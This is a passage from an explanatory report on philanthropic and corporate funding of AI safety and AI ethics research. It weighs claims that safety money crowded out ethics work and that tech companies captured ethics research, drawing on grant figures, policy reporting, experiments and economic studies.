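| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 and 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $15 million | $5 million |

The fairness programme paid for research on bias in AI systems. The safety programme was for research on how systems that learn from data can stay reliable in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. Each programme was worth about $20 million, so including both hardly changes the comparison. Open Philanthropy's $5 million may already be in its own grant totals, so adding the whole safety programme to those totals could count that money twice.

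Governments can spend much more. In April 2023 Britain promised £100 million, about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI that later became its AI safety institute. That is more than the high estimate for all safety grants that year.

Companies also pay for their own research. Around 2023, the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, probably cost between $19 million and $54 million a year. This estimate comes from multiplying the likely size of each team by the cost of employing a researcher, and may leave out much of the cost of computing. Companies had ethics teams too, but there is no comparable estimate of their cost.

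## Whether safety money crowded out ethics work

Both AI ethics and AI safety had more funding in 2025 than in 2017, so safety's rapid growth since 2023 doesn't prove that ethics lost money. Critics who say that safety crowded out ethics usually mean more than grants. They think a few donors have influenced which subjects researchers choose, what legislators spend their time on, and which dangers the public hears about.

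### The charge

Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the argument in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published on 30 November, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. Gebru wrote that donors sympathetic to effective altruism were spending large sums to prevent an AI apocalypse, and that "research priorities follow the funding". OpenAI, which its founders had set up to make advanced AI beneficial, had started a race to build larger language models. In her view, these models harmed people in marginalised groups by producing hateful text and disinformation and by reinforcing stereotypes.

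Gebru argues that safety donors drew research towards a hypothetical catastrophe and away from harms that people already suffer. She also complains that they helped pay for harmful products, which could be true even if ethics researchers lost nothing. Some of the money she cites could hardly have gone to ethics research. Anthropic had raised $704 million, which she wrote came mostly from effective altruist billionaires. But they were buying shares in a company, and most of that sum was probably never available to a charity.

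Two computer scientists applied the argument to AI policy in Washington in 2023. Deborah Raji of Berkeley told Politico that the focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She expected it to produce unsuitable laws that did little about bias, misinformation, copyright or privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI only once and choose the wrong problem. Such critics fear what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until the speculative risks have been dealt with.

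In its strongest form, the charge is that if a few rich people can pay for much of the time that researchers, legislators and journalists give to AI, there may be nobody working on the problems of people with the least money. This could happen even if no donor switched causes and no ethics group lost a grant.

### Grants

Safety donors could have crowded out ethics grants only if they were otherwise likely to fund ethics. Good Ventures seems unlikely to have done so. Up to 2023, about 88 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy recommended was for causes other than AI safety, such as global health, farm animals and pandemics. Open Philanthropy never made AI ethics one of its main causes. Without Holden Karnofsky's argument about transformative AI, it would have had little reason to fund work on AI at all.

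Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, defended its choice in 2023 by saying that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that the theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others". By this reasoning, Ford and MacArthur made ethics work less neglected, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend its money elsewhere. The older foundations may therefore have crowded out some ethics grants from safety donors.

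Jaan Tallinn's giving is closer to ethics. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. AI ethics probably received 0.5 to 5 percent. If the fund had stopped supporting AI safety and divided that money among its other causes in their existing proportions, ethics would have received 3 to 26 percent of it, or about $1 million to $7 million. The upper figure is generous because it counts as ethics everything the fairness recommenders chose. Tallinn might instead have put more into biosecurity, given his long interest in threats to humanity's survival.

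Even a small chance that safety funding displaced ethics funding matters, because the sums are so unequal. If there was a 2 percent chance that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its $400 million for 2025 on ethics, the expected loss to ethics is $8 million, more than twice what Gebru's institute, DAIR, raised to get started. That would be serious for small organisations, though the other 98 percent of the expected loss would fall on other causes or later giving.

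No foundation seems to have announced that it was moving money from ethics to safety. The closest case is the Packard Foundation's $150,000 grant for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which came from its programme on democracy, rights and governance and might otherwise have gone to a civil rights group. Packard and the McGovern Foundation also gave unknown amounts to the AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt's philanthropy now funds safety research, but its awards for ethics teaching had ended by 2020.

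Some ethics groups received more money after extinction warnings became prominent in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it added $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose at the same time, from roughly $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But MacArthur's support for DAIR fell from $500,000 a year in 2021 to about $436,000 in 2025.

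It is harder to say whether the warnings caused any of the increase. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made every kind of AI research more prominent. Humanity AI's members said they were responding to the power of technology companies, not to safety donors. But Vice President Harris announced the ten foundations' 2023 pledge while in Britain for a summit on AI safety, so concern about extreme risks at least gave the foundations a bigger audience.

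Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which created its Fairness Track in 2024, provides better evidence of such an effect. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls fairness and freedom crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing, especially now that leading experts have acknowledged that AI could cause extinction. The fund's worry about extinction therefore helped bring a little money to researchers such as Angelina Wang at Cornell, who had received nothing from the fund's other recommenders.

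### Researchers

In her essay, Gebru also criticised the way effective altruists recruit students. She wrote that they pay for campus groups whose members develop and teach AI safety courses at universities such as Stanford. She also noted that a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes, with FTX's Future Fund as sponsor. She said she had never seen such a sum in any academic field.

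The Washington Post investigated the campus programmes the following summer, in an article the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within 18 months. An Open Philanthropy fellowship offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's yearly costs. If each of the 20 groups had one leader receiving the maximum, the programme would cost about $3.9 million a year, slightly more than DAIR's starting funds.

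The article also says that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight rogue AI. That figure probably includes other work, such as building up effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a total of about $336 million for all AI safety work by then.

Open Philanthropy intended to change what students worked on. In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one of its employees replied that AI safety and the prevention of other catastrophes were "sorely neglected areas" and hoped that current students would become researchers and advocates. Venkatasubramanian called the approach a smart move because views that people form as students tend to last. Ethics funders had also tried to reach students, but through their ordinary courses, as in the Responsible Computer Science Challenge.

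Whether safety money drew students away from ethics work depends on what they would have done otherwise, and there is little evidence about that. Gabriel Mukobi, who organised Stanford's group, had previously been interested in animal welfare and meat alternatives, so in his case AI safety took a recruit from animal welfare. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by mid-2023, but nobody seems to have published a survey of their other plans. Many computer science students would probably have gone to technology companies.

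Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on preventing human extinction, expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some were more interested in rogue AI. His account is closer to what Gebru describes, since these students could have chosen to study present harms. But Edwards began developing the course in 2018, years before the $80,000 fellowships, so money for student organisers can't explain the students' interest at that time.

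The research literature does not show that ethics work shrank overall. Among the conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller examined, 2,959 used only ethics vocabulary and 2,874 used only safety vocabulary. Safety had more authors (9,634, compared with 7,264 for ethics), which is what successful recruitment would produce. However, the study mainly covers technical conferences and leaves out law journals, where many ethics researchers publish, and online forums, which safety researchers use.

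The division between the fields could make early recruitment more important. More than 80 percent of collaborations in the study were within one field, so a student who joins a safety group at 20 may later have few colleagues who work on discrimination. Safety organisations can also often pay more than ethics groups. Ethics groups may lose some applicants to safety as a result, but they would lose many of the same people to industry anyway.

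### Policymakers' time

The argument about Washington became widely known in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps people with technical expertise find government jobs. More than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

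The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes the programme. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earn $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earn $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government in this way.

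Several fellows had influential posts. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help prepare AI legislation, and all three had Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had just left OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

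Venkatasubramanian thought these posts mattered because Congress rarely concentrates on technology for long. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he said. For example, if a committee has 20 days a year for AI and its staff spend 15 designing licences for powerful models, they have five left for hiring software, facial recognition and every other present harm. The people those systems affect may wait years for another chance if Congress then drops the subject.

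Raji also objected to licensing itself, arguing that only a few large companies could meet the requirements, so licences would strengthen existing monopolies. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not smaller developers with less dangerous systems. Politico noted that many AI experts disputed Levine's claim. Which side is right depends largely on whether a law applies only to very expensive models and whether small companies eventually want to build them too.

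Politico's second example was the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to research potential risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Also in April, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at Omidyar Network and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to senators about AI's existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

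The organisations answered as follows:

- Horizon said that it did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Zwetsloot hoped that government would eventually hire enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.
- RAND said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis, and that Alstott had asked for secrecy because the proposal was unfinished. Its spokesperson argued that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.
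- Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Levine added that it funded many AI policy groups that didn't particularly share its concerns, and he rejected the suggestion that financial interests motivated its grants.

Horizon's answer about screening is not entirely convincing for the early years. Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a particular worldview. Horizon later told the Chronicle that it refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. It had begun to raise money from other funders, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

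The fellows' work was more varied than Politico's headline implies. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law to support computer chip production, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one fellow was working on how to audit AI tools for equity, an AI ethics subject. Without Horizon, some of these posts might have stayed empty. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise.

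Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of the funder's ties to AI companies. Some effective altruists agreed in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* that this was a fair concern. But a conflict of interest is not evidence of crowding out, and Politico did not identify a bill on present harms that a fellow had delayed or displaced.

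The evidence from government action soon afterwards is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in late October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that month that their analysis had informed a "key executive action" he expected the following week. If he meant this order, a think tank with safety funding helped shape a document that also addressed ethics researchers' concerns.

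Britain's AI safety summit, held days later, fits the crowding-out argument better. Three of its four round tables on risks were about extreme dangers, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said beforehand that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning shows that politicians took this danger seriously and that at least some of them had resisted it.

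Congress returned to AI in 2025, when it twice considered blocking states from passing their own AI laws. It removed the proposal both times after members of both parties objected, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). This contradicts the strict version of the "one shot" argument. It doesn't contradict a weaker version, because Congress spent part of this new opportunity to debate AI deciding whether states could act.

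Ethics groups also lobbied Congress. In September 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League, Data for Black Lives, the ACLU and Public Citizen held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought their loose alliance had far less money and coordination than the effective altruists. Horizon's influence may also outlast one term in office. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but if the claim is right, the first $3 million brought experts into this work for many more years than it funded.

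### Public attention

In June 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line in its reply to such criticism. The academic paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that extinction risk draws headlines and so diverts attention from harms already occurring.

Warnings about extinction could displace reports on problems such as biased benefits systems when newspapers have limited room for AI stories. They could also make editors and readers more interested in AI, leading to more coverage of both. Google searches for "AI ethics", the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini all rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Interest in AI was growing generally, so these increases don't show that the warnings helped, but they do make a large diversion of attention less likely.

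Safety donors have also funded journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, to cover economic growth and related policies. The outlet later published a favourable review of a book on how AI could destroy humanity. It also published articles on two subjects that concern people who study present harms: the right to sue AI companies and ChatGPT's effect on learning.

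Opponents of regulation don't always distinguish between warnings about safety and warnings about ethics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. If he is right that safety publicity has made people more suspicious of AI in general, ethics groups might find it easier to win support for regulation.

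*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on individuals directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

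The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's threat to human existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in The New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

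People worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. To test whether the same headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the table gives their effect on views of those harms. A negative number would mean that people took the harms less seriously.

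| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

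The p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, a few p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards.

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would support the distraction argument if it were real, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The two experiments differed slightly in method, because people in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and people in June rated them all. The results are good evidence against a large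 and immediate distraction, but they don't rule out a small one.

The experiments also can't show what years of coverage would do, since participants read five headlines once. More importantly, participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, while foundations have to divide limited money and senators have limited time for hearings. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a small number of donors and programme staff decide where the grants go. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how these narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

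### How economists measure crowding out

Economists have ways to test whether giving to one charitable cause reduces giving to others, but nobody seems to have applied them to money for AI research. Comparing totals is not enough, because even if safety and ethics grants both rise in a year, ethics grants might have risen faster without the competition. Economists therefore look for an event that changes giving to one cause but is unrelated to donors' interest in the others, and compare the donors it affected with similar donors it did not.

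Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied donations after deadly tornadoes, because a tornado creates a sudden need for help and where it strikes has nothing to do with how generous people are. They combined the paths of 327 deadly tornadoes in the United States between 2002 and 2017 with tax records of donations from each postcode. They concentrated on households in the same state but more than 20 miles from the path, because those nearer might have lost income or given food and shelter instead of money.

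These households gave about $2 million more to charity in total for each tornado death. Their total would have stayed the same if they had a fixed sum for charity and gave less to other causes to pay for tornado relief. Deryugina and Marx also examined charities' IRS returns and found that donations to charities near a tornado rose by more than $1 million per death, while donations to those farther away did not measurably fall.

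Other results suggest that causes sometimes compete for donations. *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* reports an experiment that showed Save the Children's videos on Facebook in postcodes chosen at random from almost 8,000 in Germany. The charity received more, but similar charities and projects lost some donations. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) found that political donations in the United States fell after natural disasters abroad. A review quoted by Deryugina and Marx calls the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for giving "decidedly mixed".

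The German result may be the most relevant, because AI ethics and AI safety are similar causes to someone who wants to do something about AI. But these studies are about households, and a foundation with a fixed yearly payout has less freedom to increase its total giving. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major appeals led people to give to other charities sooner and then less later, so a study of AI grants that covered only one year could show a gain that was only a change in timing.

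Economists also use "crowding out" to describe a fall in private donations to a charity after it receives a government grant. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* covers more than 8,000 charities and estimates that this fall equals about 72 percent of the grant, so a $1 million grant would leave a charity with only about $280,000 more. Most of the fall occurs because charities do less fundraising once they have the grant. The estimate does not measure competition between causes or how much money moves from ethics to safety.

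Testing whether safety money crowded out AI ethics work would require a full list of ethics grants by year, including renewals, which nobody has compiled. It would also require an event that changed safety funding for reasons unrelated to ethics funding. The collapse of FTX would be hard to use because, although it suddenly removed a large safety donor for reasons unrelated to AI, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and either event could have caused a later change in ethics funding. The cryptocurrency boom of 2021 might work better, because it made several safety donors much richer and had little to do with Ford's or MacArthur's interest in algorithms. Even then, a few people make most of the decisions about safety grants, so there are too few donors for a reliable statistical comparison.

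Records of unsuccessful applications would help show whether safety money drew researchers away from ethics. *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?* follows applicants to a $100 million competition and estimates that publicity and advice from the foundation helped some of the losers raise over $40 million afterwards. Researchers could use similar records to follow students who narrowly missed a safety fellowship and count how many went into ethics. If 30 out of 100 did, compared with 5 out of 100 who won the fellowship, the programme would have drawn about 25 researchers away from ethics for every 100 fellows.

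Tallinn's fund could run the most direct test on grants, because it already has recommenders' estimates of how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do. It could remove the safety groups from its computer simulation, run it again with the same budget, and see how much of the money went to ethics. Coefficient doesn't use such a simulation, but its staff could write down, before making each year's grants, where the money would go if they couldn't spend it on AI safety.

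## How funders shaped the ethics agenda

Technology companies have paid for AI ethics research too, often for studies of the kinds of product they sell. Critics, many of whom work in AI ethics, say this money led to capture, in which a funder's interests steer what a field studies or concludes, with or without explicit instructions. These critics write mostly about companies, but much of their reasoning also applies to foundations.

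### The capture argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Technology companies fund many of the researchers who judge their products.
2. Researchers anticipate what a funder will accept and choose their questions to suit.
3. The field therefore drifts towards remedies that companies can live with, such as voluntary principles and technical fixes, and away from bans.

The second premise doesn't require censorship. Suppose a computer scientist could make facial recognition equally accurate for every group or study whether police should use it at all. She expects a company that sells the technology to prefer the first project, so she proposes that one. The grant pays for two doctoral students, who become experts on accuracy and later train students of their own. The study of policing remains undone, even though nobody suppressed it.

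In *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook alone chose the winners of its research grants, so applicants had to guess its red lines. Sergio Splendore, a Milan sociologist who won a grant in 2020, disagreed that this would lead to self-censorship, saying that Facebook "rewards a project and then just waits for you to make it happen". This is a good answer to the worry about pressure after an award, but applicants guess at the red lines earlier, when they decide what to propose.

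### How many researchers had company money

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched their published CVs and websites for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. A professor counted as working on ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

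| Faculty | Number | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Working on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

"Any financial tie" includes a doctoral fellowship, an internship or a consulting job at any time in the person's career.

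The 58 percent for ethics leaves out 16 professors whose websites didn't give enough information about their funding. If none of them had company funding, the share would be 39 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 71 percent. Even the lower figure means company money was common in these departments. But professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it than AI professors in general, so the count doesn't show that companies singled out their critics. It also counts a small award from years before someone's first ethics paper the same as a large current grant. It leaves out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics.

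Abdalla and Abdalla also looked outside computer science departments. They found 17 opinion pieces by researchers on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and 10 had at least one author with a financial tie to these companies. At NeurIPS, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation.

"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper that compares technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's, says it cannot prove that the technology companies meant to influence anyone. The tobacco industry's motives became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents, and nobody has obtained similar records from technology companies.

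### Technical fixes and voluntary rules

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and left over Ito's ties to Epstein. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that talk of ethical AI had become part of an industry effort to avoid legal restrictions. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments, or restrict or ban its use. Companies can usually make money under the first two policies, so they have reason to support research that makes those two look sufficient.

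Facial recognition is Ochigame's clearest example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. A researcher who invents a better bias test helps make the milder laws workable, whatever they think of the technology.

In 2018, Ochigame also watched as the Partnership on AI, the forum that the big companies founded, drafted advice on a California bill. The bill abolished cash bail but expanded the use of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded that no adjustment would make such software fair. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. Ito complained privately that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the Media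 Lab stayed in the Partnership.

The final text did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing. Ochigame considered this an easy concession, because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such software. But that also makes profit a weaker explanation for the draft, unless the companies were defending the general idea that better data can fix an unfair system.

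Ochigame writes that most well-funded work on ethical AI suited the companies' agenda. The account is valuable because it comes from inside the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the field's best-known early fund, but it relies on a few episodes rather than a count of the funded work. The fund also supported the Massachusetts ACLU's campaign against government use of face surveillance, even though the companies opposed that kind of restriction.

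Members of official committees can also soften recommendations without funding research. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Union's AI expert group, where about half of the 52 members represented industry. Metzinger told Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, that he had proposed "red lines" against autonomous lethal weapons and against scoring citizens' behaviour as China does. Industry representatives and others objected to the phrase, and the final document called these matters "critical concerns". The EU nevertheless prohibited some kinds of social scoring in its AI Act of 2024.

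Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, thinks grants are only part of the problem. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. A professor who has never taken a company grant may still need a company's model or computers for research. Whittaker compares this to the Cold War, when the US military paid for much of American science and academics who dissented suffered for it. In extracts that the sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated, Whittaker adds that companies fund and promote "their weakest critics" and favour remedies that treat discrimination as faulty code, such as "bias bounties", which reward people for finding bias in a system.

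*Capital and CHI* (2025) takes a similar view of research on how people use computers. It introduces the term "technological capture" for the way investors' demand for growth influences technology and, in turn, the research presented at CHI, a leading conference in the field. Its argument, like Whittaker's, is theoretical. It gives a reason to expect company influence even without grants, but does not measure how large that influence is.

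### Facebook's institute in Munich

A gift from Facebook to the Technical University of Munich shows how hard it can be to tell whether money comes with conditions. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019) announced that Facebook would give $7.5 million over five years for an independent Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, to be headed by Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics. Facebook also offered its "industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them more useful in practice.

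Lütge defended Facebook's funding of the institute in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said that the written terms left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, so the institute would have less need to please Facebook in the hope of a second grant. Lütge also saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer.

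According to Kayser-Bril, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung later found that Facebook could withhold the money from year to year if it disliked the institute's choice of personnel. Replacing Lütge as director would have required Facebook's written approval. These terms undermine his argument about temporary staff. If Facebook paid in equal instalments of $1.5 million, $6 million was still at risk after the first year. A doctoral student usually needs at least three years of salary, so hiring one in the first year would have made the institute dependent on two more payments.

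Politicians had vouched for the gift without seeing the contract. In February 2019 the German government said that private money did not call the independence of research into question, but in the same reply it said it had no details of the agreement (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). Bavaria's science ministry went further that July and ruled out any influence by Facebook. Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019) shows that the ministry relied on the university's assurances and did not have the contract either.

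Still, Facebook's power to interfere is not evidence that it did, and it doesn't seem to have withheld any payment. The institute's first projects ranged from self-driving cars to regulation, according to EuroTech Universities (2019). A technical university in Munich, the home of BMW, has its own reasons to study cars, so the choice of a topic outside Facebook's business doesn't show that Facebook influenced it.

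German universities had accepted stronger conditions before. In *Corporate power and academic freedom*, Bonnell describes how the University of Mainz gave a drug company's foundation an effective veto over professorial appointments and publications at one institute. Journalists had to go to court to see the contract.

### Influence or selection

Companies and the researchers they fund usually reply that funded authors criticise the industry. Google, which had given Oxford University at least £17 million, much of it for technical research, told Williams that its grantees often publish work it disagrees with. The Oxford Internet Institute pointed to papers by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt that criticised the industry, called for stricter regulation and acknowledged money from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. These papers show that researchers can take company money and still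 criticise the industry. However, two earlier papers by the same authors on holding algorithms accountable had not mentioned DeepMind's funding.

In January 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published an article arguing that European data law does not give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Google later gave them a grant for work on a related subject, so that grant can't have caused their conclusion. Google may have chosen them because of that conclusion, or simply because they were experts.

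A funder can change what a field publishes by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers favour technical fixes, ten favour bans, and each publishes two papers a year. If companies give the first group enough money to double its output, the field will publish 40 papers a year for fixes and 20 for bans.

Medical researchers have tested whether funders influence findings by comparing studies with and without industry money. Bonnell cites a review of 1,140 biomedical studies that found industry-sponsored ones were significantly more likely to favour the sponsor. Among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, three of the four with sweetener-industry funding had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without it. Bonnell also notes that sponsored research can be accurate and still mislead. When soft-drink makers pay scientists to study exercise,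 the scientists may find real benefits, but their work draws attention away from sugar. Research on testing AI systems for bias could similarly be sound and still distract from whether anyone should use those systems.

Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI ethics. It would be harder, because a paper on fairness rarely has a result as clear as whether a drug works. Researchers could sort papers by whether they recommend voluntary principles, technical adjustments or bans, then compare each author's papers from before and after their first company grant. Until someone does this, the evidence for the capture argument's third premise will remain much weaker than the evidence for its first.

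The amount of criticism from within the field is also evidence that funders have not captured it completely. *Technology Ethics in Action*, whose introduction calls tech ethics "vague and toothless", grew out of a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the Initiative's two anchor institutions. The collection also includes an essay that seeks a middle way between "ethics-washing", in which companies use ethics to ward off regulation, and "ethics-bashing", in which critics dismiss ethics altogether.

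### What foundations preferred

Foundations don't sell AI, so they have less reason than companies to protect a product. But applicants can anticipate a foundation's wishes too. The Ford and MacArthur foundations came to AI through their work on justice and civil rights, so they would probably find it easier to justify funding an audit of a benefits system than a theorem about when two definitions of fairness conflict.

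In the early years, universities received most of the Initiative's grants, so foundation money did not consistently favour advocacy. The preference for advocacy became clearer later and is explicit in the rules of Humanity AI's open call.

At least 53 percent of the recorded foundation money for both Upturn and Data & Society before 2021 was general support, which they could have spent on slow research. The complaint that foundations mostly made short project grants is therefore only partly right, though many of the grants did last only two or three years, less time than a doctorate usually takes. Funders' wish for visible results may also have discouraged theory. The Initiative's evaluators, for instance, looked for changes in policy and practice, but a successful mathematics project may produce only a paper.

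Grantees' accounts suggest that funders influenced them, but not always through the choice of topic. Gebru worried that criticism of technology leaders could antagonise DAIR's potential donors. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations kept asking, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", meaning turn into a company. EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open models and turned to work that suited funders such as Omidyar Network. But Biderman said the reason was that other groups with far bigger budgets were already building such models, so EleutherAI might have made the same change without any encouragement from funders.

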